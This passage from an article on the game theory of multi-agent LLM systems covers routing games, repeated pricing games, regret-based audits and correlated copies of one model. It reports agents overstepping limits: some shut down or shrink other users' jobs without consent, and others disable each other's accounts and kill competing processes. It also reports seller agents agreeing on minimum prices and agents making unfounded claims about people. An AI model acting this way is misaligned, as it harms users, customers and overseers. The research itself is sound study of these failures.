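The experiment varied only how the prompt described past rounds. An agent saw either a full transcript, including its own earlier reasoning, or a summary that listed each round's results. The history reported either payoffs or regrets, where a regret was the difference in payoff between the agent's route and the best route in that round. It covered either everyone's choices or only the agent's own. The table gives the average number of agents on the connector for each of the eight combinations.

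| What the history reports | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs, own choices only | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regrets, everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regrets, own choices only | 17.5 | 17.7 |

Over the same number of rounds, an average of 13.9 simulated agents using multiplicative weights took the connector, and human subjects in an earlier experiment averaged 14.8. So the same model could fall far short of a standard learning rule or come closer to equilibrium than people did, depending on how its history was written.

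In the two-route game, only about 15% of agents with full transcripts took the less crowded route in a typical round. The average trip therefore cost at least 344, whereas 18 drivers choosing by coin toss would have averaged 305. Goodyear and colleagues suggest, based on the agents' written reasoning, that the agents often considered only the previous round. When agents received summaries instead, about 40% took the less crowded route.

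Playing closer to equilibrium helped the group in the first game but generally made the agents worse off in the second, because the equilibrium there is a bad outcome. Summaries don't always help either. In one of Park and colleagues' tests, costs alternated for a while and then stayed fixed, and GPT-4 had much higher regret when it saw only total costs than when it saw every round. The totals left out how costs changed from round to round, which the round-by-round summaries in the routing game preserved.

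Agents can also settle on an outcome other than the one-round equilibrium. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) used agents based on Gemini Pro. When the prompt asked for the highest profit in the current round, play approached the Nash equilibrium. Over longer horizons, the agents often cooperated.

One of their games is Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities. It is equivalent to a market where two firms have no costs and the price is 15 minus total output. At equilibrium each produces 5 and earns 25. The agents started there, and by the fifth round each had cut its output to 3.75 and was earning about 28.1. Either could then have earned about 31.6 by raising its output while the other's stayed the same, so both had regret. The firms gained at their customers' expense, since the price rose from 5 to 7.5.

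In the other game, users bid for shares of a resource and pay what they bid. Suppose the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two users. At equilibrium each bids 0.5, gets half and gains 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but gains 0.9. Yao and colleagues describe the low-bid outcome as maximising social welfare, but they count only the users' payoffs. If we include the seller's revenue, as in the auction bounds, welfare is 2 in both cases. They also prompted the agents in this game to signal with low bids, match low bids and punish high ones, so the result is weak evidence of spontaneous cooperation.

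With more than two agents, play became erratic when agents saw only the total of everyone's actions, even though that total determines each agent's payoff. Less information about others had made the routing agents' play more stable, so the right amount of information seems to depend on the game.

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) proves that play between agents that reason about each other eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. Each agent updates its beliefs about the others' strategies from what they do, draws one possibility at random in proportion to its current beliefs, and best-responds to it. In simulations, copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played five repeated games with each other, and the results matched the theory.

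The theorem requires agents to observe all actions and to assign some initial probability to what the others are actually doing. It also excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors. More importantly for the group's outcome, an equilibrium of a repeated game can depend on threats. Two firms that hold output at 3.75 because each expects the other to retaliate if it deviates can be in such an equilibrium, even though both have regret in every round. For agents that only predict the next round and respond to it, Kang proves convergence to an approximate equilibrium of the one-round game, which is the kind of equilibrium that price-of-anarchy bounds cover.

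### How good is the group's outcome?

Two sets of experiments from 2026 put recent models in more realistic settings. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

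In another study, three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same, and each sought its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. If customers bought from the cheapest seller, any agent could have gained by charging a penny less, so regret was probably high.

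Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which every user has a separate agent with a single coordinator that acts for all the users. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four environments:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers share a budget of computing tokens that can't cover all their jobs.
- Four programmers need their code merged before a deadline, with too little testing capacity for all of it.
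- Patients with urgent problems call a fully booked clinic, which must move someone else's appointment to fit them in.
- Groups place a shared food order or make a joint booking, and one member has a special request.

The table shows results for two Claude models when team members could exchange messages. The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the optimum. The third gives the share of urgent patients seen in time without leaving the patient they displaced unbooked.

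| Environment | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Code merging | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the fourth environment, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as teams did. Teams that couldn't exchange messages achieved only 7% and 2% of the optimum with the token budget. But in the clinic, where all agents could read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without messages, succeeding 81% of the time compared with 70% in matching episodes with messages.

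Much of the loss with the token budget came from agents that did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents were too forceful, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode.

Neither Anthropic's experiments nor *Worse Together* measures a price of anarchy, which would require specifying each agent's cost for every combination of actions and finding the worst equilibrium. Paliskara and colleagues compare teams with the optimum, but there is no evidence that the teams were at equilibrium or had low regret. Reaching only 30% of the optimum therefore doesn't contradict the guarantee of half the optimal welfare in valid utility games. Selfishness also can't explain all of the loss, because the Opus 5 coordinator had no rivals and still fell 36 points short of the optimum,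 about half of the team's 70-point shortfall.

The shared-pool game allows a closer comparison, because its equilibria are known. Groups of six copies of the same model lost between 21% and 80% of the optimal payoff, depending on the model. When the risk of catastrophe is above 50%, the worst equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. At a risk of 60%, that leaves each player with 16 units on average. Huynh and colleagues found that at some of these risk levels, most groups of Qwen3-235B or Grok 4.20 did worse than the worst equilibrium. Grok 4.20 groups always filled the pool, but they contributed so much more than needed that each player kept only 5 units on average. These groups weren't at an equilibrium, so the price of anarchy doesn't limit their losses.

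### Copies of one model

Agents that run on the same model often act alike. When 30 agents in one of Anthropic's experiments started building a game at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. The smoothness bound still holds when actions are correlated in this way, because it averages over whatever joint states occur and doesn't require agents to choose independently. But correlation can keep the agents from achieving the low regret that the bound depends on.

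In the earlier example of 100 agents and two identical links, an agent can guarantee itself an expected delay of 50.5 by picking a link at random. If the agents are copies that see the same information and never randomise, they all pick the same link as each other in every round and wait 100 units each, so each has a regret of at least 49.5 per round. No deterministic rule can avoid this, so the copies need separate random choices, different information or assigned roles.

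Random choices don't do enough to stop the copies from switching together if they all react strongly to the same information. In the earlier two-road model with linear costs, the equilibrium is stable only if the learning step is below 4, and the step grows with the number of agents. If each agent reacts to one unit of delay with a strength of 0.04, the learning step is 2 for 50 copies and 10 for 250. A trial with 50 copies would settle, but if the same software were deployed in 250 copies, nearly all of them would keep switching back and forth between the roads.

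Mixing different models does not reliably improve collective outcomes. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* reports that greater model diversity and individual reinforcement learning make overload more likely when resources are scarce, but bring it close to zero when resources are plentiful. In the shared-pool game, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always filled the pool, because nearly every copy contributed exactly its share. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group filled the pool in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen3-235B usually contributed nothing in the last round.

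### What a designer can check or enforce

A designer can measure regret without knowing how the agents work. On a shared network, the operator knows how many agents used each resource and can calculate what any one of them would have paid elsewhere. If the costs are affine with no negative coefficients, the smoothness bound then applies to the recorded rounds, whether or not regret will ever go to zero:

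average cost per agent ≤ 2.5 × optimum + 1.5 × average regret.

The operator can see the average cost directly, so the inequality is most useful for bounding the optimum from below. If trips average 45 minutes and average regret is 2 minutes, the best possible plan must average at least (45 − 3)/2.5 = 16.8 minutes. The operator can calculate this bound without computing the plan. The operator could also set a regret limit in advance and exclude agents that exceed it.

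Such an audit would have flagged the warned GPT agents in the 50-agent road game. If 47 of them stay on one road and 3 on the other, average regret is about 65 minutes per trip. If agents or conditions change over time, the audit should use adaptive regret, which also covers shorter periods. It should also restart whenever someone edits the prompt, because the old record may not predict how the agents will behave under the new one.

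Reaction speed is easier to control than regret. An operator can limit how often agents send requests, add random delays so that they don't all respond at once, or publish averages over several rounds instead of the latest figure. A limit that works in a small trial may have to be tighter in a larger deployment.

The designer may also be able to change how the cost of the shared resource rises with use. The 5/2 bound assumes affine costs that at most double when a second user joins. A fixed token budget is much more abrupt, because access adds no cost until the tokens run out and is then impossible. Charges that rise gradually as the budget runs down would bring the system closer to the games the theorems cover.

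Some of the failures in *Worse Together* had simpler remedies. With the token budget, adding a team lead told to create the most value and rank jobs by it brought Claude teams of 4 and 8 above the coordinator. For group orders, a lead made almost no difference, but a check that blocked an agent from placing the order until it had read its messages helped. When failed Opus 5 episodes were rerun with this check, 73% honoured the special request, compared with 46% in reruns without it.

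### Agents that change the game

Regret calculations take an agent's available actions as given, but agents with access to a real computer system can take actions away from each other. Once one agent can lock another out, no bound calculated from the original costs applies. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to convert the same program into three different languages, without telling them about each other. Copies disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing processes. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of these conflicts ended by force or never ended, while 98% of those between copies of Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

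Messages are less of a problem for the theorems, because a bound for low-regret agents holds however they coordinate their actions. But messages can help agents sustain agreements that leave them with high regret, as the price-fixing sellers probably did. Messages can also mislead agents. In the group-order environment, a Claude model acting as judge judged that over half of the Claude teams' episodes included at least one unfounded claim by an agent about a person. An agent that believes a false claim about what another user wants may choose its actions well for a game that differs from the one it is playing.

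A bound covers only what the model's objective measures. If a clinic's objective counts only how long urgent patients wait, agents could have low regret and achieve a nearly optimal total wait while the patients they displaced never got another appointment. Paliskara and colleagues avoided this by counting a case as a success only if the displaced patient also got a new appointment.
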